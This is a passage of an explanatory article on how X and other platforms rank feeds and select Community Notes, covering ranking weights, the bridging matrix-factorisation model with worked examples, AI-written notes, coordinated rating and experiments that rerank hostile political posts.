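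More recent reports suggest that the problem persists under the new system. In August 2026 Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You* described a study in which the posts in users' feeds didn't match the values they professed. The mismatch grew as the algorithm got better at interpreting their behaviour. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, reported research that found that X drives engagement by making users fight in the replies. A weight of 5 on replies would encourage such fights, though the existence of that weight doesn't prove that it caused them.

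### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. They then picked the ten highest-scoring tweets from the 20 or so the participant had judged, breaking ties at random.

People had asked for a more agreeable feed, and compared with Twitter's ranking, this timeline contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by people on the other political side. The fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking.

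The small pool of tweets may partly explain this side effect. Twitter had selected about half of them for engagement, so participants may have had few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, people saw far fewer hostile tweets and no more tweets from their own side. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores, so a platform could apply its own standard to many posts without overriding anyone's stated preferences.

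People choose differently when they arrange a feed for someone else. Kim and colleagues interviewed young Americans, who blamed algorithms that put engagement before quality for the gap between the news they wanted and the posts they engaged with. The study measured quality by publishers' ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites.

Kim and colleagues then asked the 20 participants to act as designers and curate a news feed for an invented person. The researchers hoped this would reduce the participants' temptation to give answers that made them look good. The resulting feeds had more reliable sources than a reference feed that maximised engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying. The participants put trustworthiness and diversity first, but balanced these against what the invented person would find relevant and entertaining. That person's social circumstances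 also affected what they thought suitable.

These designers valued diversity, whereas the participants in the Twitter audit tended to reject their opponents' tweets. Asking people "Do you want to see tweets like this?" encourages them to think about their own enjoyment, while having them design a feed for a stranger encourages them to think about what a person ought to know. Operators who say their platform follows stated preferences still have to choose which of these questions to ask.

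The curation study is weaker evidence about how people would react to such a feed. It had few participants, who had already said they wanted high-quality news and were judging their own work. None of them used the feed for a month. Designing for an imaginary person may also encourage high-minded choices, which would undo some of the benefit of the disguise. A follow-up could give people feeds that others had designed for someone like them, and measure whether they read the feeds and came back.

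### Reading time and reply bait

X changed its ranking several times in late 2026. In October, Musk said X was working on predicting how long users will look at a post and which posts they will read to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). X did not explain how it would introduce these predictions or how much they would count. In the August code, each second of predicted viewing time added 0.004 to a post's score, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, so 25 seconds added the same amount as a 20 per cent predicted chance of a like.

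Because reading time favours long posts and finishing favours short ones, using both may avoid some of the distortion that each has caused on video sites. But people also read infuriating posts to the end, so a high score on either measure doesn't mean they were pleased to have read them.

X also changed how it ranks posts that fish for replies, such as easy questions asked only to collect answers. ThePeterMick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026), one user's AI-assisted reading of the code in about early December, describes labels that X's spam-checking software puts on posts that push people to reply, share or click. X describes the effect of the reply label this way: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline."

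In the worked example, the label would remove post B's 0.150 for replies, leaving it in last place with −0.050. Post A would still score 0.077. The label targets only one kind of easily obtained reply. As with Facebook's points for comments, a sincere post that makes people furious still gets full credit for its replies. The software may also mistake a real question for bait, and that post would lose its credit for replies too.

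It isn't certain that the penalty is in force. ThePeterMick reports that X introduced the labels on 19 November, initially switched off, and now looks them up for the 200 posts it is most likely to show. The public code omits the last switch, which is in the ranking itself. ThePeterMick guesses that it is on, because looking up the labels and then ignoring them would waste effort. That is reasonable, but companies sometimes run new components for a while before letting them affect users.

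X has also been adjusting the weights. Only the proportions between weights affect the order of posts, so comparing a single weight between two dates can mislead. By ThePeterMick's account, the weight of "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, two increases of exactly 10 per cent, and had reached −55.72 by early December. The weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months, so the "not interested" penalty fell from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times. The penalty grew relative to the weight of a direct message, which stayed at 5.

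### What outsiders can check

Anyone can now search the code for explicit favouritism. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* says that earlier versions revealed a preference for Musk's posts, along with measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. A trained network can produce such a bias even if no line of code mentions a name or a party. If one party's posts have drawn more replies, the network will learn to predict more replies for them. Leibniz-HBI argues that this helps populist and right-wing accounts, because insults and disinformation provoke quick reactions. The argument is plausible, but confirming or refuting it would require the network's predictions for real users, not just the code.

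Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) collected complaints about what the January release left out. John Thickstun of Cornell University called the release "redacted" and said it gave only a pretence of transparency. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the model's training data, and Lazzaroni said that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. X's August release met some of these complaints by including the weights and the code that trains the network, but the data it supplied for experiments was synthetic and the configurations were cut down. Outsiders can therefore study how the system works, but they can't replace the invented probabilities in the worked example with real ones.

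The published code alone doesn't show whether X is running it. Some settings differ between groups of users in experiments, and others, like the reply-bait switch, are not public. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish the company's entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to verify that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

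X is testing a tool called Under the Hood that lets some users see which labels may have limited the visibility of their posts over the past month. A randomly selected group of people with accounts at least a year old can download a summary of these labels. The summary can show, for example, that X labelled an account as a source of spam, but it can't show whether the label was fair.

Publishing the formula also helps people who want to manipulate the ranking, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* warned about the 2023 release. A weight of 20 on copied links gives people a reason to ask readers to copy links, and the later code refers to a check for "copy link bait". X is better protected against organised reporting than the size of the report weight suggests. According to comments in the code, a report affects ranking only if the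 person saw the post in their home feed, and then mainly for people who behave like the reporter. A crowd that opens a post from a link in a group chat and reports it should therefore have little effect on its ranking, though *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the reports could still influence moderation.

The audit by Milli and colleagues relied on volunteers and a browser extension and needed none of X's code. A new audit could go further if X gave each volunteer the predicted probabilities for the posts in their feed. Researchers could multiply these probabilities by the public weights, apply the published adjustments and check whether the resulting order matches what the volunteer saw. They could also work out whether the angriest posts rank high because of predicted replies, shares or reading time, and so which weight X would have to change to rank them lower.

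## Community Notes: agreement across political divides

Community Notes are short corrections that X's users write and X displays beneath misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. Favouring items on this basis is called *bridging*, and researchers have also tried it on whole feeds.

Twitter began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team that built the system, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall that professional fact-checks often took days and covered few posts. Many people also didn't want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading.

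### How a note reaches readers

New contributors start by rating other people's notes. They can write their own once they have a score of five, according to Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes*, and they earn that score when their ratings match the notes' eventual status. To write a note, a contributor picks a post, writes up to 280 characters and links to a source. Readers never see the contributor's name, because early participants did not want their names on a correction of the president.

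Other contributors rate the note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. It then gives the note one of three statuses. Everyone on X can see a note with the status "Helpful", but "Not Helpful" and "Needs More Ratings" notes stay hidden from the general public. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the current team, reports that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful and five to become Not Helpful. Writers lose the right to submit notes if at least three of their last five ended up Not Helpful.

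### The model

The pilot first used a supermajority rule, under which a note passed if at least 84 per cent of its ratings were favourable. That rule fails when one side has far more raters. In a crowd of 17 against 3, a note that only the larger side likes passes with 85 per cent. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the founding study of the present system, replaced the rule with a model that predicts every rating:

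predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

- The overall mean absorbs how readily contributors in general press "Helpful".
- The rater intercept absorbs how generous one rater is compared with the rest.
- The product of the two factors absorbs viewpoint. Every rater and every note has a position on a single line, and a rater is more likely to approve of a note on the same side of zero.
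- The note intercept absorbs the approval that the other terms can't explain.

The software is given no labels for who is on the left or the right. It finds the numbers that reproduce the existing ratings with the smallest squared error, so people who rate the same notes similarly get similar factors. It is arbitrary which side gets positive factors and which gets negative ones. The software also adds a penalty for large numbers, and in the founding study the penalty on intercepts was five times the penalty on factors. The model therefore uses viewpoint to explain as much of the ratings as it can before it raises a note's intercept, which measures how helpful the note is in general.

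Only the note intercept decides whether X displays a note. The overall mean and the rater intercept describe the contributors, and the product measures how much more one side likes the note than the other. A recommender system would use the product to show each reader the notes that suit their views, but X has to make one decision for everybody. The founding study set the threshold at an intercept of 0.40.

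Suppose that 12 raters have a factor of +1 and four have a factor of −1, that the overall mean and the rater intercepts are zero, and that there are no penalties. The predicted rating for the first group is then the note's intercept plus the note's factor, and for the second group it is the intercept minus the factor. In the best fit, each prediction equals the share of that group that found the note helpful.

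| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful to raters at +1 | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Helpful to raters at −1 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Overall approval | 75% | 75% |
| Intercept + factor | 1 | 0.75 |
| Intercept − factor | 0 | 0.75 |
| Note factor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Adding the two equations for note A gives twice the intercept, so the intercept is half of 1 + 0, or 0.5. For note B it is half of 0.75 + 0.75, or 0.75. The notes would tie in a simple vote count, but the model scores B higher because approval of B doesn't depend on viewpoint. In this simplified case the intercept is the average of the two sides' approval rates, so the four raters on the smaller side together have as much weight as the 12 on the larger.

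Both notes exceed 0.40 here only because the example sets the overall mean to zero. With a mean of 0.2, the intercepts would fall to 0.3 and 0.55, and X would show only note B.

### What notes do to readers and posts

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter tested the model by surveying Twitter users outside the pilot. They randomly showed people a potentially misleading tweet either alone or with a note, and asked whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. In December 2021, notes selected by the new type of model made people 41 per cent less likely to agree, while notes that passed the 84 per cent rule reduced agreement by 22 per cent. In a second survey in April 2022, with new tweets, the model's notes reduced agreement by 26 per cent. That survey included some notes that scored too low for public display, which may have weakened the effect.

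The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, although nearly 80 per cent of Democrats and only about half of Republicans found the notes helpful. Compared with the simpler methods, bridging narrowed that gap, raising perceived helpfulness by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

However, the notes made no significant difference when the researchers asked whether the tweet was *accurate*. They suspect that some people accept the correction but still call the tweet accurate because they feel it expresses a larger truth. The researchers also left out tweets that might have harmed participants, so the surveys don't cover the most dangerous claims. In a live experiment on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet the posts than people who weren't shown the notes.

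Later studies by outsiders also had fairly encouraging results for the notes that appear. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues that judged 97 per cent of a set of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. They also cite Slaughter and colleagues, who found that reposts fell by 46 per cent after X attached a note, and Chuai and colleagues, who estimated that notes reduced spread by 62 per cent on average and doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Outsiders can't assign notes at random, so their estimates of these effects depend on how well they match posts that had notes with similar posts that didn't.

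A correction seems to affect the post more than its author. One study found no detectable drop in misleading posts by users after they were corrected (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026).

*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which posts received about 50 per cent fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10 per cent fewer when it appeared after about 48 hours. Late notes have little effect because most of the sharing has already happened. If a post already has 80 per cent of the reposts it would otherwise get, a note that halves the remainder reduces the total by only 10 per cent.

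X has tried to address the delay. According to a public comment to Meta's Oversight Board (2025), criticism of slow notes prompted X to announce a pilot of a new scoring method that November. In July 2026, Elon Musk said X would send people direct messages about posts that receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). These messages could reach people who saw a post before it was corrected, but by then they may have already believed or shared it.

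### Why most notes never appear

X never displays most of the notes people write. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) found that for 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note, no note won enough support to appear. Some of those notes were presumably wrong, badly written or unnecessary. Baxter argues that people like the system partly because the bar is high.

In June 2026, 54 per cent of the notes still marked "Needs More Ratings" had fewer than ten ratings, so they had almost no chance of appearing, whatever their quality. But more ratings alone would not get most notes shown. Among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or had already reached a verdict, Miller and colleagues found that 10.4 per cent were Helpful, 9.0 per cent were Not Helpful, and the remaining four-fifths were undecided.

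### Does agreement track truth?

If people are more willing to approve of an unwelcome note when it is true, agreement between opponents is evidence that a note is accurate. Suppose left-wing raters approve of 90 per cent of notes that favour the left, accurate or not, while right-wing raters approve of 50 per cent of the accurate ones and 10 per cent of the inaccurate ones. The probability that one rater from each side will approve is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for an accurate note and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for an inaccurate one. If half of these notes are accurate, a note that wins both approvals is accurate with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.09), or 83 per cent.

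A note that fails to win approval from both left-wing and right-wing raters still has a 38 per cent chance of being accurate. On a subject so divisive that right-wing raters approve of only 15 per cent of accurate notes, the chance of being accurate becomes 60 per cent for notes that pass and 49 per cent for notes that fail, so a failure to agree would be almost useless for judging accuracy.

Raters respond to signs of reliability. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites research by Solovev and Pröllochs in which a link to an outside source multiplied the odds of a helpful rating by 2.33, while links to highly biased sources, whether left-wing or right-wing, made a helpful rating less likely. Baxter says that even bitter opponents often agree on concrete corrections, such as a note that a video shows a bombing from two years earlier. The 97 per cent accuracy figure also supports the system, but it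 comes from notes on vaccines, a subject on which medical sources largely agree, so it is weaker evidence about notes on elections or wars.

Bridging fails on true claims that one side rejects. In 2026 an influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press website while it was updating vote counts in the Los Angeles mayoral election, and presented the changing numbers as evidence of fraud. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that the Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed the allegations, and that both people and AI systems submitted notes. None of the notes passed. In the worked example, all 12 raters on one side accept note A and all four on the other reject it. An accurate note with those votes gets the same intercept as a partisan jibe with the same votes.

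NewsGuard, which rates news sites, examined posts on X that made false claims about the November 2026 midterm elections. Only 13 carried a note, and the other 93.1 per cent did not, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). NewsGuard also counted at least four false election claims by Musk, none with a note. NewsGuard chose the posts, so the percentage isn't an estimate for all election falsehoods on X. It also doesn't distinguish posts whose notes raters disagreed on from posts that nobody wrote a note for.

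The system's designers, Wojcik and colleagues, warned that in an extreme case it might be good only at choosing notes on trivial topics. Coleman replies that most notes people see concern highly controversial subjects. He and Baxter also defend showing no note when the sides can't agree, because a correct note that one side thinks unfair may persuade nobody on that side and may reduce trust in all the other notes.

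That defence is reasonable if the aim is to change the minds of committed opponents, but it is less convincing for undecided readers, since an accurate note could inform them even if one group of raters hated it. Baxter's claim that bridging "almost works better in a polarized setting" is only half right. Strong disagreement may raise the average quality of the notes that pass, as he says, but it also increases the number of accurate notes that fail. And if both sides share a mistaken belief, bridging will favour a note that repeats it. Other scoring methods try to find a minority that is right, but bridging was not designed to do this.

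Nobody seems to have measured how many accurate notes X leaves out. Researchers could ask specialists to check a random sample of undecided notes, separating those with few ratings from those that divided the two sides. They wouldn't need X's cooperation, because the notes and ratings are both in the public data.

### Which raters to trust

Contributors differ in care and knowledge, so the system also filters raters. The founding study ran the model twice. After the first run, it dropped raters who had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66 per cent of the time or had written too many poor notes. This removed about half of all raters. In September 2022, Twitter also made the right to write notes depend on how often a contributor's ratings agreed with the final result.

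This gives people a reason to predict the verdict instead of reporting their own opinion. Alimohammadi and colleagues reran the published algorithm on ratings from before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the line fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and those who stayed there moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 raters active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note fitted a rater's viewpoint and the rating they gave it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

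The share of posts whose first note eventually became Helpful also rose less on controversial topics (from 6.1 to 12.6 per cent) than on others (from 6.2 to 19.9 per cent). Both shares rose partly because Twitter relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about the same time.

It is hard to blame the new rule alone, because in the same autumn notes became visible to all American users, Musk bought the company and the country held midterm elections. Any of these could have brought in different raters and angrier disputes. The comparison of the same 1,202 people accounts for different raters but not for angrier disputes. The weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could also mean that people had become fairer. The rule clearly creates an incentive to conform, but these data leave the size of that incentive uncertain.

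Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are, given the viewpoint the model has inferred for them. Someone who regularly disagrees with the majority would keep their influence as long as they disagreed consistently. On later data, this reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28 per cent, but the mean error by only 6 per cent.

Giving more weight to predictable raters could favor complete partisans, because they are the most predictable. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, tested a similar weighting and found that it gave more influence to raters at the political extremes. Thoughtful raters whose opinions don't fit on a single political spectrum lost influence because the model predicted their ratings badly.

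Their own method multiplies the note intercept by each rater's "quality sensitivity", a number that measures how closely the person's ratings follow the quality of notes once the model has removed the effects of their generosity and viewpoint. A partisan who ignores quality gets a low number, as does someone who presses "Helpful" every time. The software estimates all the numbers together from the ratings.

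Treating unequal raters as equals wastes information. If s is the sensitivity of each rater, equal weighting increases the variance of a note's estimated quality by a factor of

1 + (variance of s) / (mean of s)²

If half the raters have a sensitivity of 1.5 and half have 0.5, the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.25, so the factor is 1.25. Equal weighting would then need 25 ratings to match the precision of the better weights with 20. On 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 presidential election, Goyal and colleagues matched the standard model's accuracy on widely rated notes with 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings. This could make notes appear earlier, when they do the most good.

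In that test, "accuracy" means closeness to the estimate the model eventually reaches with many ratings. Neither proposal compares notes with independently checked facts, so both could lead more efficiently to a mistake that raters share. Quality sensitivity seems the more promising of the two because it at least distinguishes careful raters from predictable ones. But it still measures care by agreement with other people, so an expert who is often right when everyone else is wrong would lose influence.

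### Coordinated rating

Organised groups have tried to influence which notes appear. CJR's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that gained Helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it. The author of the post it was attached to then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote it down, and after about a day the note had lost that status. It's unclear how many of the subscribers could rate notes or did so. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty other similar appeals.

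Bridging offers some protection, because votes from one side alone can't produce a high intercept. But a group could try to look like people who disagree with each other. *Gaming Consensus*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, concluded from historical data that small coordinated groups could have given up to about a tenth of lower-quality notes the appearance of broad support. The study covers the core model without the extra defences that X and Meta add, and its authors have since added further protections to X's system. The figure therefore measures a weakness of the basic method, not the share of published notes that got there through manipulation.

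Manipulation could also hide good notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes and was very sensitive to biased raters. How well these results apply in practice depends on how closely the simulated raters resemble real ones.

Outsiders can look for such faults because X publishes the ratings and the scoring code. Slashdot dealt with bad moderators by having other users judge their decisions. That would work less well for Community Notes, because a group organised enough to pose as opponents when rating notes could presumably do the same when judging other users' ratings.

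### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI systems that propose notes. People's ratings still determine which notes X shows. X's own system, the Community Writer, produced 52 per cent of the notes that reached Helpful status in June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to a separate report that eight AI accounts write half of X's notes.

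The Community Writer starts with posts where users have asked for a note or questioned a claim. One model estimates which posts are likely to get a note rated Helpful. Versions of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, then search for evidence and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. After the notes are submitted, software checks their ratings every minute and deletes those that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

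The Community Writer uses volunteers' time efficiently, producing 52 per cent of Helpful notes from 22 per cent of all ratings. Among posts that had notes from it and from someone else, its note came first 60 per cent of the time. Daily Helpful notes from all writers rose by 86 per cent in about a year. For 42 per cent of posts with a Helpful note, no person had proposed one. The team takes this to mean that people saw the AI's note and were content with it, but some might have written their own if the AI had not written one first.

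X limits how many notes each AI account may submit, and sets the limit by a "hit rate":

(Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes

Two imaginary AI writers have each submitted 100 notes. One corrects the captions of old photographs and ends with 22 notes rated Helpful, two Not Helpful and 76 undecided. Its hit rate is 20 per cent, which allows it up to 500 notes a day. The other corrects election rumours and ends with eight Helpful, three Not Helpful and 89 undecided. Its hit rate is 5 per cent, so it may submit only about 15 a day, even if all its notes were accurate.

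The quota therefore rewards developers for avoiding subjects on which accurate notes divide people. The Community Writer's selection of posts also tends to avoid these subjects. In the largest pool, it keeps only 17 per cent of posts, which reduces coverage of the posts on which people wrote successful notes from 73 to 56 per cent. A separate allowance for important but disputed claims would weaken this incentive, though raters would spend more time on notes that may never appear.

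AI drafting can also make agreement easier to reach. De and colleagues had a language model combine several failed notes on a post into 100 candidate notes. They simulated how a varied jury of raters would react to each one, filtered out biased or speculative drafts and kept the highest-scoring note. In an experiment with 100 posts, people preferred the result to the best existing note 75 per cent of the time. This would help when a sound correction fails because of a sarcastic tone or a missing fact. But optimising notes for predicted approval favours wording that leaves out whatever one side doesn't want to read.

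DiResta, who built an AI writer for the midterms, ran into the more basic problem of getting access to official information. State and local government websites often block automated visitors, and election officials may answer a rumour on Facebook, where her software can't read it. The software then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere.

### Beyond X

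Meta, TikTok and YouTube have all adopted versions of the system. In 2025 Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and introduced notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The rules in Meta's *Community Notes* are similar to X's, with a longer limit of 500 characters and a compulsory link to a source. Meta also infers people's viewpoints from how they rated earlier notes. Its explanation for users gives the example of three football fans. Two agree about everything and the third disagrees with them, so a note that all three like is more impressive than one that only the first two like.

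In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there too. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, said notes were not an adequate replacement. The Straits Times report of this came from AFP, a news agency that works for Meta's fact-checking programme and so has an interest in its survival.

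The board's conclusion is still sound, partly because the two systems are not independent. Miller and colleagues cite a comparison by Zhao and Naaman, who found that crowds were faster than professionals but tended to build on professional fact-checks on common subjects. A platform that stops paying fact-checkers may therefore also weaken its notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) examines whether platforms could reuse notes when the same claim appears elsewhere, which would save work but wouldn't supply the original research.

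Meta could learn more from its Latin American tests by ending professional checks in some of the 16 countries before others. It could then compare how many false posts receive a correction, how quickly they receive it, and how many notes cite fact-checkers who would no longer be working.

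## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge: feeds ranked to reduce hostility

X applies bridging to a small number of notes, and each has to wait for people to rate it. A feed has to order dozens of posts in about a second, before people on both sides have had a chance to rate most of them. In 2024 a team led by Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether software could instead recognise posts that make Democrats and Republicans less hostile to each other. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which cover 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X.

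Their main outcome was *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other side. Participants rated each party's voters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and said how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The researchers combined the answers into an index. The average thermometer gap was about 40 degrees, the gap for someone who gives their own side 80 and the other side 40.

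### Five alternative rankings

The researchers held a competition for new ranking algorithms, and expert judges helped choose three entries. The researchers chose two more themselves, both built on tools from Jigsaw, a Google unit that partly funded those two tests.

Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened a feed, the extension sent the text of roughly the first 50 posts to the researchers' server and displayed what the server returned. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where they were. The control group's posts were also sent to the server but returned in their original order, so slower loading can't explain the results.

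The first Jigsaw ranking, "Uprank Bridging", uses classifiers to estimate how strongly a post or comment shows reasoning, personal experience, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. It averages the six scores and puts the highest first. The second, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", subtracts two penalties:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Persuasion" here means manipulative rhetoric: fearmongering, stereotyping, and a combined measure of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. "Toxicity" averages the scores for toxic language, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity.

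Suppose a nurse writes movingly about a hospital closure and ends by calling the other party heartless monsters. The post might score 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity. A polite question about bus times might score 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The first ranking puts the nurse's post first, 0.5 to 0.3. The second gives it 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0 and the question 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.2, so the question comes first. Neither formula includes predicted engagement, although the platform's algorithm had already chosen the 50 posts. Both rankings moved posts by about 15 places in a list of 50.

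The other three rankings brought in posts from outside the feed:

- "Diverse Approval" replaced posts about political or social issues with others that a language model expected both parties to like. The model rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Democrat and the average Republican would find each post. A post needed at least 3 from both, and its lower score set its priority, so a post with two 4s beat one with a 5 and a 3.
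- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that a language model judged ideologically surprising, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also picked posts that a participant would probably disagree with from sources they usually agreed with, and the reverse. Its designers hoped to correct the belief that opponents are more extreme and more alike than they really are.
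- "Add News" inserted posts from 95 news organisations that two rating services considered reliable, up to 15 per cent of a person's daily feed. A quarter came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones, and the software matched them to topics the person already saw.

### A little less hostility and a slightly worse experience

The table shows each ranking's effect compared with the control group. The first two columns are in standard deviations and the others in minutes per day. A dagger marks results with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect this large less than one time in 20.

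| Ranking | Polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
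| All five pooled | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

The pooled fall in polarisation includes a drop of about 1.5 degrees in the thermometer gap. The gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so Stray and colleagues equate the drop with undoing two and a half years of growth. Participants became slightly warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own by about the same amount. Someone who hopes for friendlier relations between the parties may value the first change more, but both count equally in the index.

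Only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarisation significantly by themselves, and the data aren't enough to conclude that either worked better than the other three. Across all five, the researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for opponents, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. Even "Add News", which was meant to inform people, did not improve their scores on a quiz about recent headlines.

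Stray and colleagues measured experience by asking people whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen something bad for the world. The decline came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers suggest that news can be depressing, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that posts from strangers may have displaced ones people valued. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had the best combination of results, because it reduced polarisation without a significant decline in experience.

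### Is there always a price?

A company is on the "Pareto frontier" if it can't make its feed better for society without making it worse for business. If every platform were there, each of these rankings should have reduced the time people spent wherever it reduced hostility. Facebook's results mostly fit that pattern. On X, however, the ranking "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" increased the time people spent while the same participants became less polarised. That one exception is enough to support Stray and colleagues' conclusion that nobody should assume every platform is on the frontier.

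The evidence for that exception is less solid. The extra 0.32 minutes on X is only 19 seconds a day, though about a tenth of the three minutes participants averaged there on their computers. The pooled figures for time are almost identical to those for the two Jigsaw rankings alone. A simple average of the five rows would give a gain of only 0.13 minutes on X, so the pooled result is probably weak evidence about the other three rankings. Diverse Approval, the closest in principle to Community Notes, reduced time on X by half a minute.

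In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford points out that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. The researchers say they don't know why X differed, but Stafford speculates that it had promoted infuriating material so heavily that users found the new feeds a relief. Time spent on the platform is also only a proxy for what a business wants, so X would need to know whether advertising revenue and retention rose too, and whether people had moved some of their use from phones to computers.

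### Hiding hostile posts on X

An earlier experiment targeted hostile posts more directly. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

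A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. It flagged posts that expressed at least four. These made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After three days with an unaltered feed, participants spent a week in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, a browser extension moved flagged posts so far down the feed that people in the treatment group saw 91 per cent fewer of them. In the second, with 529 people, it added flagged posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

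People who saw less of this material became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about five points out of 100 among people who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about as much among those who saw more, but the emotional effects had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. About three-quarters of participants said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X, so few are likely to have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

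Earlier experiments with Meta changed the order or political mix of people's feeds without affecting polarisation. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, explains this well in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025). He says that changing how much people see from each side does little, but targeting animosity has a measurable effect. A chronological feed can still be full of insults, and a post from an opponent may be either a friendly argument or an attack.

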